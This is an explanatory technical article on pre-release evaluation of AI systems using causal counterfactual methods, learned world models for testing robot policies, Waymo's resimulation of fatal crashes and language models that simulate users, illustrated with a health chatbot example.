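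Trial data can refute two of the assumptions if the trial included at least two models with different performance. The first, performance monotonicity, implies that where both models gave the same output for the same kinds of patients, outcomes should be at least as good under the better model. The second, that giving no alert is neutral, implies that outcomes should be equal where neither model gave an alert. This could fail if doctors are less vigilant when an accurate model gives no alert. Passing these checks does not prove the assumptions, since they might still fail for a new model whose performance lies outside the range in the trial. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend trials with several models that differ both in performance and in the patients they flag.

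A chatbot developer may have such a trial if it released earlier versions to randomly chosen users. As with importance weights, it would have to group the replies, for example as "answer" or "refuse". Otherwise nearly every case would lack a match, and the bounds would be close to the minimum and maximum. The bounds also apply only to the population in the trial, so a trial with adults would not answer the company's question about teenagers.

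## What a learned causal model can recover from data

With the methods so far, evaluators answer one question at a time and need a separate formula for each. A more ambitious approach is to learn every equation of a structural causal model from data. Evaluators could then use the model to answer any question, including whether the woman with the burst appendix would have avoided surgery if the candidate had answered her.

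*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) describes how to build such a model. The analyst first draws a causal diagram. A separate neural network then computes each variable from its causes and a noise input, which is one or more random numbers representing unrecorded influences. Training adjusts each network until its outputs have the same distribution as the data for any given values of the causes. For example, if 30% of the users who received a certain reply waited more than three days before seeing a doctor, then the network, given that reply, should output more than three days for 30% of the random draws.

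To predict an average, evaluators put the candidate in place of the old assistant, draw fresh noise many times and average the results. A question about one person needs that person's own noise. The standard procedure, which comes from Pearl, has three steps:

1. Infer the noise from what happened (abduction).
2. Change the mechanism (action).
3. Run the model again with the same noise (prediction).

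Suppose the learned equation for the number of days that users with a certain complaint wait is

$$
\text{days} \leftarrow
\begin{cases}
2+2\varepsilon & \text{after the old model's reply}\\
2\varepsilon & \text{after the candidate's reply}
\end{cases}
$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A woman waited 3.5 days after the old model's reply, so her $\varepsilon$ was 0.75. With the same $\varepsilon$ and the candidate's reply, she would have waited 1.5 days.

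The first step is to infer the noise that produced an observation, which means running a network backwards. For simple quantities, Pawlowski and colleagues use networks that are invertible by design. For images, they train a second network to estimate the noise from the image.

Researchers tested one method for learning causal models on pictures of handwritten digits, which they had altered so that thicker strokes were also brighter. Because they had written the true equations, they could calculate how each digit should look with thicker strokes and compare that with the model's answer. The average error per pixel, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, was 17.6 with the correct graph, 31.8 when the graph lacked the arrow from thickness to brightness, and 41.6 when it had no arrows at all. Yet the model missing only that arrow had a better overall fit score than the correct one (−5,527 against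 −5,693, where higher is better), so choosing between the two graphs by that score would have meant picking the wrong one.

Such a check is rarely possible with real data. Pawlowski and colleagues also trained a model on brain scans and generated pictures of how a person's brain would look at another age. They suggest that a second scan a few years later could serve as an approximate check, if their graph is right, but no comparable check exists for the woman with the burst appendix.

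### Same data, opposite answers

The trial in which half the users came to harm under each assistant shows how little a good fit can mean. Let $u$ be an unrecorded coin toss for each user, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let $a$ be 0 for the old assistant and 1 for the candidate. Here are two possible equations for harm:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{model A:}\quad & y \leftarrow u\\
\text{model B:}\quad & y \leftarrow u \ \text{ if } a=0, \qquad y \leftarrow 1-u \ \text{ if } a=1
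\end{aligned}
$$

For a user who came to harm under the old assistant, the inferred noise is $u=1$ in both models. Under the candidate assistant, model A predicts harm for the same user, while model B predicts none.

Both models fit the data equally well, so training could produce either one, or a mixture in which some outcomes flip and others don't. The user's probability of escaping harm could be anything from 0 to 1, so a perfect fit doesn't show what would have happened in an individual case.

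The waiting times have the same problem. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) gives an example that amounts to replacing $2\varepsilon$ with $2(1-\varepsilon)$ for the candidate. Waiting times after the candidate's reply are still spread evenly between 0 and 2 days, but the woman who waited 3.5 days would now have waited 0.5 days instead of 1.5. Her counterfactual waiting time changes even though the graph is correct and there is no hidden confounding.

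### Assumptions that settle the answer

One way to choose between these equations is to assume that people keep their rank. The woman waited longer than 75% of users under the old assistant, so she would also have waited longer than 75% under the candidate, which gives 1.5 days. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that the answer is unique if the following conditions hold:

- The graph is known and there is no hidden confounding.
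- The outcome is a continuous quantity, and a single noise number accounts for all the remaining variation in it.
- The outcome always rises with the noise, or always falls with it, whatever the values of the causes.

The last condition could easily fail for a chatbot. If the people who waited longest did so because they trusted the old assistant's advice, they might be the first to leave for the hospital when the candidate tells them to go.

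For an outcome such as harm or no harm, the corresponding assumption is monotonicity, which means that a candidate with the lower harm rate harms nobody whom the old model would have spared. In the earlier example, with 10 harmed users in 100 under the old model and 4 under the candidate, the trial alone showed that the candidate would have spared between 60% and 100% of the 10. Under monotonicity, the 4 must be among the 10, so the candidate would have spared exactly 60% of them. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) calls assumptions of this kind plausible but untestable.

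People usually differ in more than one unrecorded way, and then assuming that each person keeps their rank is no longer enough to determine individual counterfactuals. Suppose two independent traits, caution and access to a doctor, determine how a user reacts, and each follows a bell curve. On a chart with one trait on each axis, the users form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman use this symmetry to build a rival to any such model. The rival leaves the traits unchanged under the old assistant but rotates them under the candidate before applying the original equation. With a quarter turn, the value used as a user's caution under the old assistant is used as their access to a doctor under the candidate. The rival produces exactly the same data but different individual counterfactuals, unless rotation makes no difference to the outcome, in which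 case one number could have replaced the two traits.

This impossibility result holds even with unlimited data, a known graph and no hidden confounding. To get a unique answer, the analyst has to assume something about the form of the equations.

Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, study equations that lose no information, so that the causes and the outcome together reveal the noise exactly. They prove that the data determine the counterfactuals in three situations:

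| Situation | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| No hidden confounding | The outcome always rises, or always falls, with a single noise number |
| Hidden confounding, with an instrument | As above for the noise, and the instrument strongly influences the action and takes at least as many values as the action does |
| Recorded variables account for all the confounding | The noise and the outcome may have several dimensions, but the recorded variables have to vary enough in their relation to the noise |

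For a router that chooses between two models, an instrument with two values can be enough. The results suit quantities such as waiting time better than harm itself, because "harmed" and "not harmed" are only two values, too few to recover all of a person's unrecorded circumstances.

A learned model can give correct counterfactuals without recovering the true noise. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (Chen and Du, 2025) proves that two models agree on every counterfactual question if a one-to-one relabeling of each variable's noise turns one model into the other. The relabeling must not depend on the values of that variable's causes. Measuring $\varepsilon$ in percent meets this condition, but replacing $\varepsilon$ with $1-\varepsilon$ only for users of the candidate violates it, because that relabeling depends on which assistant replied.

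Chen and Du find conditions under which all models that fit the data are related in this way. The analyst has to know the order in which the variables arise, and there must be no hidden confounding. An outcome may have several parts, such as the days a user waits and how ill she is on arrival. The first part must depend only on the first noise number, but the second part may depend on both. Each part must also either always rise or always fall as its own noise number increases. These conditions exclude the rotations, which would mix the second number into the first part. The analyst has to decide which part comes first, and the opposite order would generally give different counterfactuals.

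### Looking for a rival model

Evaluators can search for a second model that fits the data and gives a different answer, instead of proving that the answer is unique. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman train one model in the usual way, then train another to fit the data equally well while disagreeing with the first model's counterfactuals as much as possible. The largest disagreement the second model can reach without fitting worse estimates how wrong the first could be.

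They tried this on the digit experiment's equation for brightness, which meets the conditions for a unique answer. The second model's fit got worse as soon as it disagreed with the first. In an artificial case with two noise variables and two outcomes, the fit stayed good until the mean squared disagreement reached about 1. They had scaled this case so that changing the cause altered the outcome by about 1 on the same measure, so the first model's answers could have been as inaccurate as always predicting no change.

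A search like this can miss the rival model that disagrees most, so finding only a small disagreement is weaker evidence than a proof. The result also holds only for the kind of equations that both models may use, and the error could be larger if the true equation has a different form.

Xia, Pan and Bareinboim (2022), in *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation*, train two models for each question. They train one to give the lowest possible answer and the other to give the highest, while requiring both to follow the same graph and reproduce all the available data from logs and experiments. The method returns an answer only if the two models agree. For the trial with 10 and 4 harmed users, the models would give 60% and 100%, so the method would return no answer, but evaluators could still report the two values as bounds.

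The method allows for hidden confounding, as long as the graph shows where it may occur. Xia and colleagues prove that the method always decides correctly whether the data and the graph determine the answer, given the right graph, variables with finitely many values, unlimited data and perfect training. Real training only approximates this. In 32 simulated cases, a version trained to generate data that a second network could not distinguish from the original data did better on average than one that calculated probabilities directly. The direct version often treated answers as determined when they were not, which Xia and colleagues consider dangerous because people may act on the resulting number. When the answer was determined and the sample was large enough, the better version's error was consistently below 0.05, or five percentage points. An error close to that limit would be much larger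 than a harm rate of 1%.

Data can settle some strict counterfactuals about groups. Suppose users choose between two assistants, and 40% choose the first and 60% the second. Those who choose the second have a harm rate of 2%. In a trial that gives the second assistant to a random sample of all users, the rate is 3%. What would have happened to the people who chose the first assistant if they had used the second? Call their harm rate $h$. The trial's rate is an average over both groups, so

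$$0.6\times 2\% + 0.4\times h = 3\%$$

and $h$ is 4.5%. This effect on the people who chose a certain option is among the four kinds of question that Xia and colleagues tested. It doesn't tell us which of those people would have come to harm.

### Reusing the same random draws

When an outcome has more than two categories, even the order in which a program lists them can change the counterfactual. The probabilities below come from an example by Oberst and Sontag, applied here to what a user does after reading a reply.

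| What the user does | After the old model's reply | After the candidate's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 0% |
| Asks a pharmacist | 25% | 25% |
| Sees a doctor | 30% | 25% |
| Goes to a hospital | 20% | 50% |

A simple program can simulate the choice by laying the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and picking a random point. If a user asked a pharmacist after the old reply, their point was between 0.25 and 0.5. With the candidate's probabilities, a point in that range means "sees a doctor" if the program lists the doctor before the hospital, but "goes to a hospital" if it lists the hospital first. Both orders reproduce the table exactly, so no data can determine which to use.

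The first answer is also odd because the user switches from the pharmacist to the doctor, even though the candidate's reply makes seeing a doctor less likely and leaves the probability of asking a pharmacist unchanged. Oberst and Sontag exclude such cases by assuming counterfactual stability, which means that an outcome can change from one category to another only if the new category's probability is multiplied by a larger factor than the old category's. For two categories, this implies monotonicity.

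Their Gumbel-max model satisfies the assumption. For each option $j$, with probability $p_j$, it draws a random number $g_j$ from a bell-like, lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. The outcome is

$$y=\arg\max_j\,\{\log p_j+g_j\}$$

that is, the option with the largest sum. With Gumbel noise, each option wins with exactly its own probability. For a counterfactual, the model keeps the $g_j$ and replaces the $p_j$. Nobody knows a real user's $g_j$, so the method draws many sets of numbers that would have led to what she did. In the example, she would still ask a pharmacist with probability 77% and would go to a hospital with probability 23%.

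The apparent precision of these numbers depends on the assumption. In the coin-toss example, Gumbel-max always picks model A, in which the same users come to harm under both assistants. In the trial with 10 and 4 harmed users, it gives 60%, the bottom of the range. Haugh and Singal (2022) object in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* that the method implicitly fixes the causal mechanism. In a breast cancer case study, they calculate lower and upper bounds instead.

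Oberst and Sontag used their model to find cases worth a closer look. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and trained a treatment policy on the records. Because they had removed blood sugar and diabetes from the records, the policy did worse than the simulated doctors, as expected. But importance weighting, simulation with the learned model and the counterfactual estimate all rated it better than the doctors. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. One patient's full record showed that this was wrong because the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low.

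Evaluators could use individual counterfactuals of a chatbot's users in the same way, to choose which conversations experts should read. The counterfactuals would not be evidence that the candidate is safer, because they inherit every error in the learned model. In the sepsis test, the expert's advantage came from information the model didn't have.

A language model's random draws can be recorded, so the noise doesn't have to be inferred. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and separate software picks one at random. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) use the Gumbel-max formula for this step and store the state of the random number generator at every token. They can then change a word and regenerate the text after it with the same draws, which shows what the system would have written if that word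 had been different.

In one experiment, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure and loses it when she touches it. The model then regenerated the story after her name was changed to Maeve in the first sentence. With new random draws, the story diverged after a few words. With the original draws, it stayed the same for longer, but the captain wished for her lost love and he returned. The name change therefore caused the different ending. Across 4,000 altered replies to questions from a public chat collection, continuations with the original draws were consistently closer to the original text than continuations with new ones.

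A developer could use this to ask whether a harmful reply would still have occurred if the user had left out one sentence. But the answer depends on the sampling software, since another sampler can produce every reply with the same probability and still give a different counterfactual. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge this and also tested a sampler without counterfactual stability. They cite Haugh and Singal's argument that stability must be justified for each application and sometimes permits counterfactuals it was meant to exclude. If the logs come from a service with a different sampler, Gumbel-max is again only one of many conventions. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the technique to generate alternative versions of student writing, but text written by a person has no original Gumbel draws to recover.

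Comparing two models also takes fewer samples when they share random draws. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports reaching the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples on several benchmarks. Sharing draws doesn't change each model's average score, but it can change the share of prompts on which one beats the other. Suppose two models each give a good answer half the time. With independent draws, each beats the other on a quarter of the prompts. If shared draws make them succeed and fail together, neither ever wins. The study found that win rates on Chatbot Arena prompts differed between shared and independent draws. A developer that reports a win rate should therefore say whether the models shared draws, but this isn't needed for a rate of harmful replies, which is the same either way.

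### What a release decision needs

Most questions before a release concern rates, such as how many users will come to harm with the candidate, whether that is fewer than with the old model, and whether the answer differs for teenagers. These are questions about interventions, and their answers are the same under causal models A and B. If harm falls from 10 users in 100 to 4, it falls by 6 whether or not those 4 are among the original 10.

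Other questions do need individual counterfactuals. The woman with the burst appendix might want to know whether the old model's advice caused her surgery, for example to claim compensation. A developer might want to know how many people are safe with the old model but would be harmed by the new one. In the same example, this could be anywhere from none to 4 in 100. A developer that considers harming new people worse than leaving existing harm in place would have to base its decision on that range, or defend an assumption that narrows it.

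A developer that needs only rates can train a model to estimate them without modeling individual noise. *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (Kim, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that generates outcomes with the distribution they would have under an intervention. These outcomes are counterfactual only in the loose sense. The method works for actions with many possible values, such as drug doses, and for complex outcomes such as images. Like the doubly robust estimator, it combines an outcome model with weights, but it learns the weights directly instead of dividing by estimated probabilities, a step that can be unstable when there are many possible actions.

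The method needs overlap but not a complete causal graph. It also assumes that some features of the situation and the action determine the outcome in the same way in every environment. Kim and colleagues support the method with proofs of error bounds, not experiments. The health company's move to teenagers doesn't meet the overlap requirement, and the assumption about shared features is doubtful there.

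The results of methods that use a causal graph depend on how the graph was obtained. As Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues note, observational data can only narrow the possibilities to a group of graphs that imply the same statistical patterns. A correlation between two variables, for instance, doesn't by itself show which causes the other. For an AI system, some arrows in the graph are certain, because the message comes before the reply and engineers know which inputs the model received. It is harder to justify leaving arrows out, such as those from an unrecorded illness to both the user's decision to wait and the harm.

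Even experiments may not reveal such an omission. Xia and colleagues describe a casino with three slot machines, where customers win 40% of the time whether they choose a machine themselves or are assigned one at random. The obvious graph has a single arrow, from the machine to winning, and implies that a customer would have had the same 40% chance on any other machine. But the casino might be predicting each customer's choice from their mood and setting that machine's win rate to 40%, with a higher rate on one of the other machines and a lower rate on the third. A customer who chose machine 2 would then have had a 60% chance on machine 0. Both accounts fit the logs and the experiment, and both give the same estimate of the overall win rate.

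## Learned simulators for robots and driverless cars

Developers of robots and driverless cars already test AI systems inside learned models of the environment, and they can check many of the models' predictions against real trials. A robot's policy is the program that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl", into movements. Testing a policy on hardware is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions an evaluation in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work.

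An action-conditioned world model predicts the next observation from past observations and the policy's action. The ones used for robots are mostly video generators that researchers have trained on recordings of robots at work. A test inside such a model has five steps:

1. The evaluators give the policy a starting image and an instruction.
2. The policy chooses a short sequence of movements.
3. The world model generates the video that should follow from those movements.
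4. The policy receives the end of that video as its new camera image, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until the task ends.
5. A person, or a language model that accepts images, judges whether the task succeeded.

Write $\hat o_t$ for the generated image at time $t$, $a_t$ for the movement, $\ell$ for the instruction and $M$ for the world model. The loop is then

$$
a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid \hat o_t,\ell),\qquad \hat o_{t+1}\sim M(\cdot\mid \hat o_0,\dots,\hat o_t,\;a_0,\dots,a_t)
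$$

and the share of successful runs estimates the policy's success rate. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, argue that a single model could in principle evaluate any policy on any task, because every robot works in the same physical world under the same laws.

### Movements missing from the data

A world model learns those laws only from the movements in its training data. Many recordings come from skilled people steering the robot by remote control, or from a single policy that does nearly the same thing each time it sees the same scene. If the gripper closes around the cube in nearly every recording, a model can predict the video from the scene alone and ignore the movement. It will then show a successful grasp even for a policy that misses by a centimeter. This is another case of the overlap problem, which can be present even when the model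 fits the recordings well.

Quevedo and colleagues measured the effect using LIBERO, a conventional hand-written simulator, as a stand-in for the real world. They tested OpenVLA, a policy that had produced part of the world model's training data, and then added random noise to its movements to make it unfamiliar to the world model. The first row shows their results averaged over four groups of tasks.

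| Policy | Success rate in LIBERO | Success rate in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 67% | 42% |
| with a little noise | 9% | 50% |
| with more noise | 6% | 28% |
| with the most noise | 0% | 12% |

The world model underestimated the familiar policy's success rate and greatly overestimated those of the unfamiliar ones. Quevedo and colleagues conclude that it still preserves rankings, but this holds only within each of their two experiments, where it correctly ordered the four groups of tasks in one and the three noise levels in the other. Across the experiments, the slightly noisy policy scores higher in the world model than the original, although it succeeds far less often in LIBERO. The margins of error are wide enough that the reversal could be chance, but the world model clearly failed to reproduce a gap of almost 60 percentage points.

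Randomization helps here, as it did with Bing's advertisements. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) describes a training method in which a robot plays freely with objects while software adds random noise to its movements and records the noise. The method then trains the world model to generate videos that vary with the noise as the real ones do. If pushing a little harder than planned tends to move the cube farther in the recordings, it should do so in the generated videos too. The robot's policy sees more of the scene than the world model does, so the unseen part can confound the effects of the planned movements, but not those of the noise, because the noise is random.

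On one real robot setup, this raised the correlation between predicted and actual success rates from 0.47 to 0.79. On another, with a two-armed robot, it raised the correlation from 0.30 to 0.69 for the model Cosmos3 and from 0.33 to 0.49 for the model DreamDojo. DreamDojo ended with the lower correlation even though its videos were more realistic by the usual measures, so realism is a poor guide to whether a simulator predicts success. Ma and colleagues similarly found, across 324,000 simulated video segments, that staying faithful to the robot's movements over a long run mattered more than realistic frames. Their human graders scored the outcome separately from the picture quality, because a clean and steady video can still end with the wrong result.

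### Errors that build up over a run

Each generated image is the starting point for the next, so a mistake can persist and grow. If the video shows the cube slightly too far to the left, the policy reaches to the left, and the next prediction starts from a position that never occurred in reality and may not be in the training data. Ma and colleagues chain 20 to 30 segments together to make a complete run. If each segment had a 2% chance of an error that changes the outcome, about 40% of runs with 25 segments would contain at least one. Some errors are harmless, since the policy may still pick up the cube, just in the wrong place.

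Generating several frames at once reduces the number of successive predictions. Quevedo and colleagues got the most accurate arm movements with blocks of up to nine frames, while blocks of 19 made the movements worse.

Some validation studies avoid part of the problem by replaying recorded robot movements in the world model instead of running the policy inside it. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used six policies that had each completed the same 90 sessions on real robots. The world model generated videos from the first image and the movements recorded in each session, and GPT-5 judged the videos. Predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.98. *OSCAR* (2026) uses the same design with seven policies and 65 sessions.

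This is an easier test than a closed loop because the recorded movements were responses to what really happened, so they contain clues about the outcome. For example, a robot that has missed a cup will often reach for it again, and a model could learn that repeated reaching means failure. The method also needs a recording of the real trial, so it can check a world model but can't replace the trial.

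### Rankings and success rates

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the closed-loop study with the most detailed checks on real robots. The team adapted the company's video generator, Veo 2, to predict the views of four cameras around a two-armed robot. They ran eight versions of a policy in this simulator on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged the 8-second videos. For comparison, the team ran more than 1,600 real trials, including the later tests with altered scenes.

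The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. But the predicted rates were too low. A high correlation doesn't rule this out, because a simulator that halved every success rate would still have a correlation of 1.

Choromanski and colleagues therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation, which measures how costly the ranking mistakes are. With $R_i$ for the real success rate of policy $i$, it is

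$$
\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{the simulator puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}]
$$

Suppose three policies succeed in 60%, 50% and 20% of real trials, and the simulator swaps the order of the first two. Those two are each misranked against a policy 10 points away, and the third is ranked correctly, so the result is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.07. Swapping policies with nearly equal success rates adds little to the result. This measure also ignores errors in the simulated success rates that don't change the ranking.

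Other world models err in the opposite direction. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared three policies on three tasks, and both world models it tested made the tasks easier than they were in reality. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that an ordinary world model tended to show failed grasps as successes. On the best-fit line, its predicted success rate is 0.919 times the true rate plus 8.7 percentage points, so a policy that always fails would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. Additional training on counterfactual examples cut the average error, measured against a conventional simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

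The bias can run in either direction, and in the OpenVLA experiment it ran in both within one model, so evaluators can't apply a standard correction. They need real trials to measure their own simulator's error, which may change with the next policy. For safety, showing failures as successes is the worse error because it hides the failures the test should find.

Correlations have continued to rise. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, reports a correlation of 0.989 between eight policies' simulated results and their scores on RoboArena, a public ranking based on real robots. As with OpenAI's replay forecasts, a high correlation is easier to reach when the true rates are widely spread, so this figure doesn't show that the simulator can separate two similar versions of a policy. Developers often have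 to choose between such versions.

The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that agreement also depends on which policies the researchers tested. A simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new one that gets into unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. *WorldEval* (2025) may be especially prone to this because it drives its video generator with internal representations from the policy's own network. The real environment responds only to the robot's movements, but these representations could also reveal which policy is acting. The generator could then learn how often each known policy succeeds and reproduce that rate, which would look like accurate simulation until someone tested a new policy.

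### Unfamiliar objects and hazards

Choromanski and colleagues also tested scenes unlike those in the policies' training data. They changed a photograph of the scene with an image editor, generated the remaining camera views with another version of Veo, and then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would affect success least and an unfamiliar object to handle would affect it most, with a new background in between. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 and a rank violation of 0.06, but the predicted rates were again too low, and the comparison covers only a few kinds of change.

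The videos also showed why the policy failed. When instructed to put a pink brush in the bowl, it moved toward a banana, a more familiar object. The simulator was less useful for comparing five policies on unfamiliar objects, because all five policies did badly and differed little.

The researchers looked for hazards by generating scenes in which safety depended on what the robot did. In one, the robot was told to quickly grab a red block near a person's hand, and the simulated gripper touched the hand. In another, the simulated robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The researchers then staged both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things.

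These results show that the simulator can find real hazards. The study gives examples rather than rates, so it doesn't show how many hazards the simulator misses or how many of its alarms are false. In one generated video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. A developer can catch a false alarm by repeating the scene with props, but can't do this for a hazard that never appeared in the simulation. The 8-second runs also can't show a danger that takes a minute to develop.

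### Fatal crashes with a different driver

Driverless-car companies used "what if" simulation before video generators were good enough for it. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) simulated how Waymo's driving software would have performed in fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Fatal crashes are so rare that, according to estimates they cite, an automated system would have to drive more than 10 billion miles before anyone could show statistically that it prevents them.

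An engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing the purpose of the study or who would run the simulations. Waymo then replaced one driver at a time with its software, in a simulator engineered using three-dimensional maps of the same roads rather than learned from video. The final set had 72 crashes and 91 replaced drivers. Of these drivers, 52 were initiators, who made the first unexpected move, and 39 were responders, who had to react to it.

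| Result with Waymo's software | Initiators | Responders |
|---|---|---|
| Crash avoided | 52 | 32 |
| Crash less severe | 0 | 4 |
| Crash unchanged | 0 | 3 |

All three unchanged crashes were cases in which another vehicle hit the car from behind.

The method resembles the three-step procedure for strict counterfactuals, with a crash reconstruction in place of the inferred noise. But if the original driver was speeding, a car that kept to the limit would have reached the junction later and might have missed the other vehicle by luck. Scanlon and colleagues therefore adjusted the start of each responder simulation so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. As a result, the simulations measure how well the software handles a dangerous encounter, not whether that particular crash would have happened.

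The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it looks. Those drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned across oncoming traffic, and software that reliably obeys traffic rules avoids such crashes almost automatically. The set also contains only crashes that a human driver failed to avoid, so many other human drivers would have done better too. It can't include crashes that people avoid but the software would cause. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that driverless cars may fail in new ways and that the study doesn't fully estimate the cars' effect on safety.

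### How the other driver would have reacted

Other road users might react differently when the software takes a different path from the original driver, but Scanlon and colleagues assumed they would not. In their simulations, the other party kept to its original course without braking or swerving, even if it had tried to avoid the real crash. In a causal diagram, this assumption removes the arrow from the replaced car's movements to the other party's.

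They call the assumption conservative, since drivers often do something to avoid an imminent collision and any sensible reaction would make the software's task easier. This is reasonable for the last seconds before impact, but less clearly so for what came earlier. As Scanlon and colleagues note, the other driver's decision to turn may have depended on how fast the original car was going, and people may misread a driverless car's intentions or drive differently near one. Hard braking can also prevent one crash and cause another with the car behind, but the records seldom showed where the surrounding traffic was, so most of the simulations left that traffic out.

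The assumption matters little for the initiators, because the software never created the conflict. Of the 32 crashes avoided by responders, 20 required no urgent braking or steering. The other 12 did, and some had small margins, so slightly different positions or reactions might have changed the result. If all 12 had ended in a collision, the share of responder crashes avoided would fall from 82% to 51%. This pessimistic calculation shows how much the result depends on a few seconds of reconstructed movement. Running each simulation five times produced almost identical results, so the software was consistent, but this doesn't test whether the reconstruction was accurate.

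Waymo (2026) has since introduced a learned world model based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Waymo's model produces camera images and lidar, the laser distance measurements that the cars also use. Engineers can start from a recorded drive and ask, for example, whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can also send the car along a different route, change the weather, or set the behavior of other road users. Setting that behavior lets engineers vary what was previously a fixed assumption about other drivers, but someone still has to decide which reactions are realistic.

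Because Genie 3 learned from a vast range of videos, the model can also generate events that Waymo's cars have never encountered, including a tornado and an elephant on the road. These events have the least real data to check the simulation against, and Waymo's announcement gives no figures on how well simulated outcomes match real ones. Such scenes can still help engineers find weaknesses, but the simulated results don't show how likely the car is to survive a real tornado.

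### The record on the road

Waymo's cars have driven far enough for direct comparisons with people. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected under the human benchmark. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The Drive reports that a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a crash rate per mile 68% lower than that of human drivers over about 50 million miles, but it considers the limitations of the available data the study's main lesson.

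In the resimulation, Waymo's software avoided the crash in 84 of 91 roles, or 92%. That is close to the 95% on the road, but the two figures measure different things, so their agreement doesn't validate the simulation. The 92% is the share of dangerous encounters, reconstructed from fatal crashes in one city, that ended without a collision when 2021 software was driving. The 95% comes from comparing crashes per mile in several cities, with newer software, and it counts any serious crash that only a driverless car would have had. The road record is therefore better evidence of overall safety, but it was available only after the cars were in use, and it can't show whether any single reconstructed crash would have gone as simulated.

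### Conversation as a harder case

Physical objects behave the same way whatever handles them. A cube that slips from a robot's gripper falls under both the old policy and the new one, in a laboratory or a kitchen. A world model may learn this behavior badly, but better data can correct it. By contrast, people's reactions to an assistant's advice depend on their age, their illness and how much they trust the assistant, and its earlier answers can change that trust.

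People can also see the outcome of a robot trial within seconds, such as whether the banana is in the bowl, and the team at Google DeepMind could repeat a dangerous scene with props. But a health company may have to wait weeks to learn whether a user came to harm, and it can't stage an encounter with a seriously ill teenager.

Conversations also have no equivalent of the unresponsive driver, who is a rough worst case when testing a car. A user who doesn't react to a health assistant is neither harmed by its bad advice nor helped by its good advice, so assuming no reaction would remove most of the effect that the company wants to measure. The simulator therefore has to predict how users will react.

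Randomly varying the system's actions is one technique that could carry over. A company could randomly choose a share of harmless replies, add a sentence urging the user to see a doctor, and measure how this changes what people write next. If simulated users don't change their messages in the same way, the user simulator has the same fault as a robot simulator whose predictions don't depend on the gripper's movements.

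## Language models standing in for users

A simulated user is a language model prompted or trained to play a person who interacts with the system under test. It can react to replies that no real user has seen and play people who are missing from the logs. The health company could have a model play a 15-year-old with a stomach ache, let the candidate answer, and continue the conversation for any number of turns.

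### Prompting and training

The simplest method is persona prompting, in which evaluators give a general-purpose model a short description, such as "you are a 15-year-old girl", along with a goal and instructions on how to behave. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes a platform that uses this method to test how AI systems affect people, with a hidden adversarial goal added to each persona. Five internal experts rated the realism of six candidate models in ten scenarios, and the team used the ratings to pick Claude Sonnet 5 to play the users. These ratings measure how plausible the messages look to experts, but they don't show whether real people would have reacted the same way.

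The other method is to train a model on logged conversations, with the roles reversed so that it learns to write the user's messages. With $m_t$ for the user's message at turn $t$, $r_t$ for the assistant's reply and $h_{t-1}$ for everything before that turn, the probability of a conversation is

$$
P(\text{conversation})=\prod_{t} P(m_t\mid h_{t-1})\;\pi(r_t\mid h_{t-1},m_t)
$$

Training fits the first factor to real users' messages. To test a candidate, evaluators keep that factor and replace the policy $\pi$ with the candidate's. This works if the fitted factor still describes users when the replies in $h_{t-1}$ come from a different assistant.

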